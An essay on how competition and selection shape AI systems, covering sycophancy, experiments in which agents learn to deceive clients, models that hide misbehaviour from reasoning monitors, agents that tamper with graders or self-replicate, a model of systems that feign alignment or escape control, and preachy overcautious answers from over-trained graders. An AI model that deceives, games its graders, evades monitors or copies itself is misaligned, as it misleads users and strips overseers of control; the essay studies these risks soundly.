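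People may choose things that are not good for them. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who talked to a sycophantic assistant became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who talked to a neutral one. A company that tracks only whether users return will not see this difference.

The example's assumption that more flattery always keeps more users is more doubtful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one model by varying its instructions. On a standard test, the model agreed with users' stated opinions 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 71.7% with no special instructions and 89.5% when told to be strongly sycophantic. About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss politics or to improve an email. Participants found the accurate version less respectful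 and less satisfying than the rest, but they did not rate either of the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one.

The experiment had only about fifty people per version in each task, so it could have missed a modest difference. Taken at face value, it suggests that a model loses approval by flattering too little but gains none by flattering more than models already do. If the third assistant in the example retained users no better than the second, the mean would reach only 0.58 after ten rounds and could never pass 0.65. Selection of this kind would still remove the bluntest assistants, but it would not produce increasingly extreme flatterers. Both experiments measured ratings or stated preferences rather than retention.

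### Correlated traits

We can't tell from a positive covariance why flattering assistants do well. Perhaps users come back for warmth and don't care about flattery, but warmer assistants also flatter more. Flattery would then be a correlated trait, one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection.

Plant and animal breeders have an equation for this, worked out by the biologist Russell Lande, that splits the change in a trait into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the trait's heritable variance multiplied by its effect on success. The indirect part is the sum, over every other trait, of that trait's effect on success multiplied by its covariance with the first trait. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* applies the equation to flowers.

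Suppose the three assistants score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for warmth, and that retention rises by 0.5 for each full point of warmth and not at all for flattery. This gives the same retention rates as before. The direct part for flattery is now zero, but the covariance between warmth and flattery is 0.04. Multiplying that by 0.5 gives 0.02, so flattery rises exactly as fast as it did when users were assumed to like it. The company could not tell from the retention figures alone whether its users wanted warmth or flattery. To find out, it would have to build an assistant that was warm but didn't flatter, and see whether people stayed.

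Such links can differ by direction, so seeing how selection for one trait affects another can mislead people about the reverse. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes experiments on small computer programs that copy themselves and can perform logical operations. When the researchers rewarded an operation called EQU, the programs also came to perform more of another, OR. When they rewarded OR, the programs lost EQU completely.

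Correlated traits also appear when developers train a single model. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warmer became less reliable and more sycophantic, even though the instructions for making the training answers warmer required every factual detail to stay the same.

### A market for arithmetic

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that competition will select for harmful AI systems. Such arguments are mostly abstract, but in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small simulation in which they could watch selection happen. They set up populations of 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936)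 without a calculator.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined an agent 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they ignored mistakes but charged an agent one unit for every token it wrote (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers removed it. To create a replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". This setup met all three of Lewontin's conditions. The agents could not have been scheming, because they had no memory, got no feedback and were never told about the payments or bankruptcies.

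At first, agents in both markets answered about 37% of questions correctly and wrote a little over 300 tokens per answer, so the average agent lost more than 200 units a round. Over ten runs, fines for mistakes raised accuracy from 37% to 94%, and answers grew from 312 tokens to 443. Charging for tokens cut answers from 309 tokens to 160. It also cut accuracy from 37% to 10%, although payment in that market did not depend on accuracy.

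This happened because a language model does long multiplication much better when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and the number of tokens used had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In the market that charged for tokens, agents that wrote out their steps went broke, and the prompts that told them to work carefully disappeared. The surviving prompts contained phrases like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market contained phrases like "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

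Some of the change might have come from transmission, in the terms of Price's equation, because Claude wrote the new prompts and might have tended to make them longer or more careful whichever agents survived. To test this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs this was not statistically significant, but they could not rule out that the rewriting favoured careful prompts. If it did, it might account for about half of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes. That market still ended significantly more accurate than the neutral condition, though its answers were not significantly longer. The collapse in the other market is more convincing evidence of selection, because any tendency to write careful prompts would have worked against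 it.

The experiment shows that selection can ruin a trait that nobody priced and no agent was trying to change, but not how often this happens. The researchers used one model and one kind of task, adjusted some settings in a pilot, and chose two traits they already knew were linked. They also assumed that customers would keep paying full price for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents that do poor work would fare worse wherever customers check it. But most AI users do pay for tokens, directly or indirectly, and a lot of work goes unchecked.

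### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied how competition affects models through training. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text. Another AI model played an audience of twenty simulated people, who each commented on both versions and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model only on the winning text. A second method, which also trained it to predict the audience's comments, generally worked slightly better.

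The trained models then competed against their original versions on new material, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content. These are the results for the second method, where a 50% win rate means a tie.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Share of texts with harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
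| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou had told the models to stick to the truth. One trained model nevertheless described a watch case as soft silicone in an advertisement, though the product description did not mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

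These figures look smaller than those in the paper's summary, which gives the harms as relative increases. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. In absolute terms, Llama misrepresented about three more products in every thousand. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter while its win rate rose, so the trade-off described in the title does not always hold.

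It seems that competition reliably made the models better at pleasing their audience, but that the harm that came with it also depended on who the audience was. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of a short biography, the models won about as often or more. Misrepresentation and populism again rose by nearly a fifth on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

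The experiment involved selection among texts rather than models. The audience's favourite version went into the training data and the other did not, so the experiment shows what happens to a single model trained on a crowd's choices. This is close to what OpenAI did with its users' thumbs-up ratings, and less like a market in which whole products succeed or fail.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

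Ying, Dai and colleagues also use the language of evolution in *Evolving Deception* (2026). In their Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o is given the truth and counts the lies. After a bidding session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions.

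Ying and colleagues tested six leading models of 2025 on 50 such contracts. When nobody had mentioned deception, GPT-5 won 6% of its bids before the rewrite and 48% after it. The share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%, and for the other five models it rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The agents often stated outright in their notes that they would deceive the client. In another version of the experiment, the researchers steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception, and the deceptive strategies carried over better to new contracts.

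The agents told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised their instructions, so the revision mostly made them lie more often and more persuasively. An agent could also win with a strategy meant to be honest, and Gemini won every time with one, although the title says that deception wins when agents evolve. But the auditor found more separate false claims per session in Gemini's "honest" bids than in its ordinary ones, which makes it hard to tell what was being compared. Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a game theory term for a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Showing that would have required a population and many rounds, but they had each agent revise its instructions only once.

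Biologists would call this Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls AI evolution Darwinian when people or programs select among existing variants, and Lamarckian when later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Each of Ying's agents has exactly one successor, so all have the same fitness, the covariance term in Price's equation is zero, and the whole change comes from transmission. The same is true of El and Zou's models. Of the three experiments, only Pilgrim's involves selection among agents.

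The difference affects who could have foreseen the trait. Ying's agents wrote down that they meant to deceive, so a developer who read their notes would have known. The agents in Pilgrim's market had no plan to write down. Anyone who read the prompts could have noticed the orders to be silent, but somebody had to check the sums to learn that the answers had become worthless.

### Real customers

None of the three experiments took place in a real market. In the experiments by El and Zou and by Ying and colleagues, simulated buyers judge a seller only by its words. They never receive the goods, write a review or ask for a refund. El and Zou point out that real users have other sources of information and might punish fabrication. Ying and colleagues make a similar point about reputation. Such a penalty would weaken the link between lying and success, and might reverse it.

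El and Zou ran one test with people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the original, and participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which closely matches the simulation. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received a product, so they couldn't discover that its description was false. The test confirms that the trained model was more persuasive, but not that a company using it would keep its customers.

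Companies can also intervene. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job because of its subject. They met no similar barrier with the sales or social media tasks.

Measuring how selection affects a trait in real products would require scoring each version for that trait and comparing the scores with how many users each version kept. In April 2025, OpenAI already knew which GPT-4o candidate brought users back. If it had also scored each candidate for sycophancy, it could have calculated the covariance between sycophancy and user retention before the launch.

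## Is AI bred by people or selected by its environment?

OpenAI's staff acted like dog breeders when they released the version of GPT-4o that users preferred, because they could have chosen another. But nobody decides which bacteria survive in a pond, so nobody can be held responsible for the result. Since 2023, a few philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether AI is bred like dogs or evolves like bacteria, and whether it could shift from one to the other.

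### The case for selfish machines

Hendrycks (2023) began the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that competition between companies and between armies will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. He called an AI selfish if it pursues its own ends with little regard for people.

He illustrated this with a story he called speculative. Companies give AI agents goals and limits, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may rarely commit a crime, but it has options that a law-abiding agent lacks, so it does better and other companies adopt agents like it. Meanwhile, the people who check the agents' work find nothing wrong for months and stop checking. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors,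 perhaps within minutes, and the original designers' intentions hardly matter.

Evolution also produces cooperation. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubted that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems that surpassed them at everything. A careful developer could not solve the problem alone, since less altruistic systems would outcompete the altruistic one it built.

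The weak step in Hendrycks's argument is from competition to selfishness. In the simulated market for arithmetic, fines for mistakes made the agents far more accurate, while charges for length ruined them. Competition was equally intense in both cases, so Hendrycks needs to show that bad conduct will be rewarded. How often it is rewarded depends on what customers notice and what the law punishes.

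### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise the more basic objection that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them without much resembling evolution in nature. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from Godfrey-Smith, who places populations along several scales instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. One scale measures how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Others measure whether small changes have small effects on success, and whether success comes from an individual's own traits or from luck. Many cases are far from clearly Darwinian. Empires grow at different rates but have no offspring, and most computer viruses spread without mutating.

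AI is unusual on several of these scales. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so separate lineages can merge. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once, while animals change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the role of people, who direct the changes with some foresight. The more people direct the changes, the less anyone can infer about AI from the behaviour of wild animals.

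Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* treats domestication as the better comparison for AI, since domestic animals also evolve, but under people's control. A dog that attacks someone usually dies or at least has no puppies. People have also bred some dogs for aggression towards other animals, so the outcome depends on what breeders want. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral. If domestication means that people control breeding, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam and find mates unsupervised.

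AI developers mostly want obedient and helpful systems. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry argues that companies, customers and regulators push so hard for these traits that AI has become annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. On this account, GPT-4o was bred to be too docile.

Competition may keep a company from breeding AI for the traits it thinks best. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with other risky technologies, such as nuclear power and aviation, and argue that even ruthless commercial competition differs from blind selection and need not produce selfish machines. Aviation supports their argument well. Airlines compete fiercely on price, yet flying has become much safer over the decades, because a crash frightens passengers and regulators can ground a fleet. When Boeing rushed out the 737 MAX to match a new Airbus, two of the aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, and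 American regulators then grounded the model for 20 months. But the harm from a chatbot that flatters its users is less conspicuous than a crash, so this kind of correction may come late or not at all.

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Boudry points out that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and that criminals could breed AI for attacks. He attributes such harm to human intentions, including the wish for profit, and not to blind evolution. Under the domestication view, breeders therefore cannot blame evolution for the harm. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without supervision.

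### How breeding could get out of hand

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this condition may soon hold. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), they distinguish two settings. In a breeder setting, people set the selection criterion and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment and people lose control of copying.

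Their evidence includes decades of experiments with digital organisms. In one called Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites that exploited other programs evolved, although nobody had programmed them to, and then parasites of those parasites evolved. Because such simple programs can evolve to exploit others, Müller and colleagues expect evolving AI to become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence.

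They place some current research between the two settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, so they still decide what counts as success. He is right that people set the selection criterion, but no person in this loop chooses which agent to rewrite.

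A breeder can lose control by breeding for the wrong trait. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, neither of which helps an animal escape, but developers select AI for intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, warns that this will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape. Boudry replies that programmers have been improving chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control. His example shows that skill alone doesn't produce a wish to escape, but it is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess computer can only choose moves, while companies give agents passwords, internet access and the ability to run code.

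Developers can also lose control of a model when too many people share it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can copy and modify the model. The developer may have selected for docility, but a social media platform can then select for engagement and a hacker for skill at attacks. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, since thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central programme, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type. Different breeders may well keep AI systems varied, but Boudry's answer doesn't address whether a model can be recalled. OpenAI could undo the April 2025 update because it ran every copy itself, whereas the publisher of an open model cannot recall other people's copies to remove an unwanted trait.

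Attempts to regain control of AI may make things worse, as antibiotics do when they leave resistant bacteria alive. Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to evade it. Boudry agrees, and thinks it plausible that some AI will go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which docile AI systems hunt feral ones and neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. In a footnote he mentions an exception, the large animals that humans hunted to extinction. This is a problem for his argument because those animals lost to a more intelligent species. He answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people.

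In July 2026, the journal PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case and a response, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which the systems had broken into computers to do so. They conceded that this ability did not come from evolution, but argued that it would allow evolution to start if the copies varied and passed on their differences. Citing the precautionary principle, they also wanted policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

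Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), considers that principle one-sided because it covers the risks of a new technology but not what people lose by going without it. He gives the example of European countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although covid caused far more clots. He still endorses his opponents' main proposal, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and disagrees with them mostly about how near the danger is.

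### Judging a black box from the outside

The reply's most important argument is about AI that people still control. Müller and colleagues say that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", a term from biology that here means based on outward traits. People who breed an AI without seeing how it works will therefore miss a catastrophic failure if it is rare enough.

Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000. A company that tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If users then hold 100 million conversations a day, the disaster will happen about a thousand times daily.

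Boudry accepts that judging only by behaviour carries some risk, but answers that every breeder before modern genetics was in the same position. People turned wolves into dogs without knowing how heredity worked. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that opacity alone takes control away, because a breeder who can't explain a trait can still refuse to breed from an animal that has it.

The comparison with dog breeding is much weaker as reassurance, because dog breeding had hidden failures too. Many Cavalier King Charles spaniels develop a disease of the heart valves, often in middle age, when they may already have had puppies. Breeders who chose young dogs by their looks passed the disease on. Breeders also worked slowly, a few puppies at a time, while a company may give the same faulty model to hundreds of millions of people in a week. Responsible breeders now have their dogs' hearts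 examined and wait before breeding from them. The equivalent for AI is to release a model gradually and keep looking for failures, which a company can do without understanding the network.

Deception would make outward behaviour an even poorer guide. Boudry doubts that language models deceive in the biological sense. He argues that they have learned from human writing and will write a liar's lines when a story calls for them, but that whether the lie succeeds has no effect on whether a deployed model is propagated. That goes too far, because OpenAI chose among its GPT-4o candidates partly by how users responded. A version that pleased people with falsehoods, even without intending to deceive, therefore had a better chance of being used to build the next one.

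He adds that companies retrain models whenever they catch them deceiving, which he counts as domestication. Such retraining removes the deception that testers detect. It may also favour deception they don't detect, depending on how hard each kind is to produce, and one can model this.

### When penalties favour alignment

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents such a model. Its individuals are units of computing power, each large enough to run one copy of an AI model, and units that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage. A unit can spend all its resources on making more units, or divert a fraction c of them to doing something useful for people. Lo and Zhao call the useful behaviour "aligned" and the alternative "self-directed", regardless of the system's inner aims.

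Alignment is costly, but selection can favour some of it even without penalties. In each cycle of training and release there is a probability p that a shared failure, such as a fault in the lineage's weights or hardware, strikes all its units at once. The survivors then need help to recover. If people restore only the aligned units, alignment works like an insurance policy. The share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is then:

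Aligned share = p/c − (1 − p) × h

Here h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If a shared failure strikes in 2% of cycles and alignment costs 10%, a lineage that depends wholly on people will behave well 20% of the time. Once h reaches about 0.2, the aligned share falls to zero. An AI lineage could thus lose its incentive to help people long before it could do without them. (The formula assumes that people never mistake one kind of behaviour for the other. If they do, the share is lower.)

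People can do more than withhold repairs, since at present they decide which systems run. So Lo and Zhao add a penalty that cuts the number of copies a system makes if evaluators judge it to be self-directed. A self-directed system can get around the penalty by looking aligned, or escape by copying itself through channels that people don't control. In their example, alignment reduces a system's growth by 10%, looking aligned by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one honest or openly self-directed system in ten. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions or the penalty.

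| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Only looks aligned | Escapes | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Aligned |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Only looks aligned |

In this example, aligned systems win only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-directed systems lose less from the penalty than they would from behaving well, so they spread. Above it, the penalties that fall by mistake on some aligned systems are large enough for impostors to overtake them.

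The range depends heavily on how well people evaluate. If they halved their error rate to 5%, any penalty above about 11% would favour alignment, including a total ban on copying. If instead looking aligned carried a disadvantage of only 11%, no penalty would work. So how well evaluators judge matters more than how severely they penalise, which supports Müller and colleagues' warning about judging from the outside. It also supports Boudry, because a breeder who judges reasonably well can succeed.

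Both kinds of cheating have precedents. When researchers strongly penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems. Neither case involved lineages competing over generations, but a population where this behaviour occurs already has the variants that selection would need.

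Lo and Zhao then remove the penalties, to represent a time when copying no longer depends on people. The penalties' effects last only if people keep rewarding alignment in some other way. If people help all systems equally, alignment reduces copying by 5% per cycle, and a human generation spans 50 cycles of training and release, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within that generation. If people's help still favours alignment, some of it survives and the decline can be slow. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share was still at least 87% after one human generation, although it was on its way to between 20% and 48%, so people living through that period might easily conclude that all was well.

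These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real costs or error rates. The model also assumes that AI lineages compete to replicate, so it can't show whether today's AI is bred or selected. It does show why the difference matters, since people can use penalties only while they control copying.

### Signs that a deployment can evolve

To govern AI on this basis, regulators would need to recognise when a breeder setting is turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking the whole deployment, including the memory and tools around the model, for five properties:

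1. It can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
3. Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging models or agents that rewrite themselves.
4. Something favours some variants over others, such as benchmarks, user engagement or success at evading controls.
5. It can act on its surroundings through a browser, cloud services, robots or an organisation's procedures.

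The April 2025 version of GPT-4o clearly had the second, third and fourth properties, which is why flattery could build up from one version to the next. But it did not copy itself, so OpenAI was still its breeder.

Rana and Singh would also make developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records, like a kennel club's pedigrees, listing the ancestry of each system's prompts, memory, tools, fine-tuned parts and reward models. These records could let an investigator trace a harmful trait to the change that introduced it, and perhaps to whoever approved that change. Developers could release an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, and if they could revoke every variant.

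The proposal is more practical than a general warning about evolution. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but they mostly offer prohibitions and don't say how much of each property is too much. Someone who modifies an open model at home may also be unwilling to keep records.

### Can any control keep up?

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, think that no safeguard can work in the long run against machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. The parts of such machinery would affect the world in countless ways, and any effects that helped the parts persist would become more common, whether or not any system aimed at them. A control system would have to detect, predict and correct these effects, but it could model only a fraction of them. Machines also need different conditions from living things, so Landry and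 Ellen conclude that selection would gradually remake the environment to suit the machines, until people could no longer live in it.

They are right that selection never stops and that control can lapse. However, pressure in one direction doesn't guarantee movement in that direction. In the earlier example of the three assistants, developers cancelled the selection for flattery by retraining them a little each month. Selection also needs variants to act on, and in Lo and Zhao's model it cannot bring back a type that is missing from the population unless something reintroduces it. People eradicated smallpox even though the virus was evolving. Controllers don't need to predict every effect of a system to stop it from reproducing.

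Landry and Ellen could answer that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and that over centuries a single lapse might be enough. That is a serious worry about machinery that already sustains itself, but it is also a reason not to build such machinery, and people can still choose not to.

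## When does technology govern technology?

Self-sustaining machinery is still hypothetical, but software already routinely runs, tests and stops other software, mostly without a person deciding each case. Few people mind this, and few would want to approve every adjustment to a power grid by hand. Whether they should worry depends on how much control they have handed over.

In 2013, the philosopher Luciano Floridi classified technologies by what they stand between. A first-order technology stands between a person and nature, as an axe does between a woodcutter and a log. A second-order technology stands between a person and another technology, as a screwdriver does between a carpenter and a screw. With a third-order technology, the user is a technology too, as when scanners read barcodes or when computers in high-frequency trading trade with one another faster than anyone can follow. The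 people who benefit from a third-order chain may not know it exists. Floridi saw no need for a fourth order, because one can divide any longer chain into triples.

These orders identify who uses a technology, but not who decides what it should do. A thermostat that turns a boiler on and off in an empty house is third-order, but it only carries out a rule that a person set. Suppose a landlord instead lets software rate the boilers in his buildings and reorder whichever model scores best. Technology then evaluates other technology. Suppose also that manufacturers start designing boilers to score well with the software, even where its ratings are mistaken. The software now shapes the criterion for a good boiler, although nobody decided that it should. These are three degrees of technology governing technology, and people give up more of the decision at each.

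### When every part follows its rules

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to much of the internet, had a long outage that involved only the mildest degree of technology governing technology. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that updates the addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that returns numerical addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of these records for a service like DynamoDB, far too many to edit by hand, so a program called the DNS Planner monitors the machines that distribute the traffic and regularly writes a new plan for which of them to list. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, independently apply the latest plan, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

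On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had confirmed at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but the Planner then produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of these and began deleting much older plans, as its designers intended. At that moment the slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use. The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in northern Virginia and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

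The fault spread through other programs that were following their own rules. The software that manages AWS's rented servers checks each physical machine every few minutes and renews a kind of lease on it, and these checks needed DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, leases ran out. When it came back at 2:25 a.m., the software had so many leases to renew at once that they expired before it could finish. Later, the system that connects new servers to the network fell behind. Automatic health checks then failed servers that were not yet connected, and repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back.

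People intervened at several points. Engineers found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. They had no established procedure for the jammed lease system, so they tried several remedies before they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system at 4:14. At 9:36 they switched off the mechanism that removed equipment after failed health checks. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., after fourteen and a half hours, although engineers were still repairing some customers' databases the next morning. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

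Engineers could later explain every step of the outage, which OpenAI could not do for its flattering model. Nobody decided to delete the addresses, but people had designed an Enactor to check a plan's age only once, and they could change that. So there is little doubt that AWS had to answer for the outage. People took a long time to regain control, though, partly because they relied on the same systems that had failed. Engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue, and a faulty subsystem kept customers from filing support requests.

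Stock exchanges use this kind of automation to pause trading. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes while automated traders passed contracts back and forth. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock index future for five seconds, because the next trades would have moved the price past a threshold that people had chosen in advance, when they had time to think. No one ordered that particular pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

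They can also choose badly. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. As the index neared a limit, investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it that week. The software had applied the rule correctly, and the regulator could fix the mistake quickly because it knew exactly which rule had caused it.

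### Models that grade, teach and build models

Grading a chatbot's answers requires judgement, unlike applying a rule such as "pause for five seconds". Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers often have models do the rating. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles about harmful behaviour. A model answered provocative questions, criticised its answers using a principle and rewrote them. The researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used its choices to train another model, whose scores served as the reward. People still rated answers for helpfulness.

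People wrote the principles, but a grading model applied them in each case, so the selection criterion was the grader's interpretation of the principles. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against the grader's scores produced preachy answers full of stock reassurance that nobody had asked for, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". They then reworded some principles to discourage harsh or exaggerated reactions. It is much easier for a company to correct its own grader than to change its customers' tastes.

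Models also write training data for other models, and traits can pass along with it unnoticed. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. A person who read the lists would have found nothing about owls, so someone can approve training data without knowing what a model will learn from it.

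Models increasingly write the code as well. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

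METR also sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mainly an index of benchmark scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The result depends on the method, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

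METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

The words "well-specified" matter as much as the speed, because they mean somebody has already decided what counts as success. Models are much worse at deciding this themselves. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR employees found none of them useful. So for now AI does a growing share of the building while people choose most of the tests. But faster building also makes it harder for people to judge the work. If eight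 times as much code arrives each day, staff must spend less time on each change, hire many more reviewers or let another model review the code.

OpenAI stops its models using a combination of human orders and automated checks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains models during research and monitors them afterwards. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds once someone decides to stop a research job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains the mechanism. Each time a job needs more output from a model, software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it is on the stop list. There is a delay because the system briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request.

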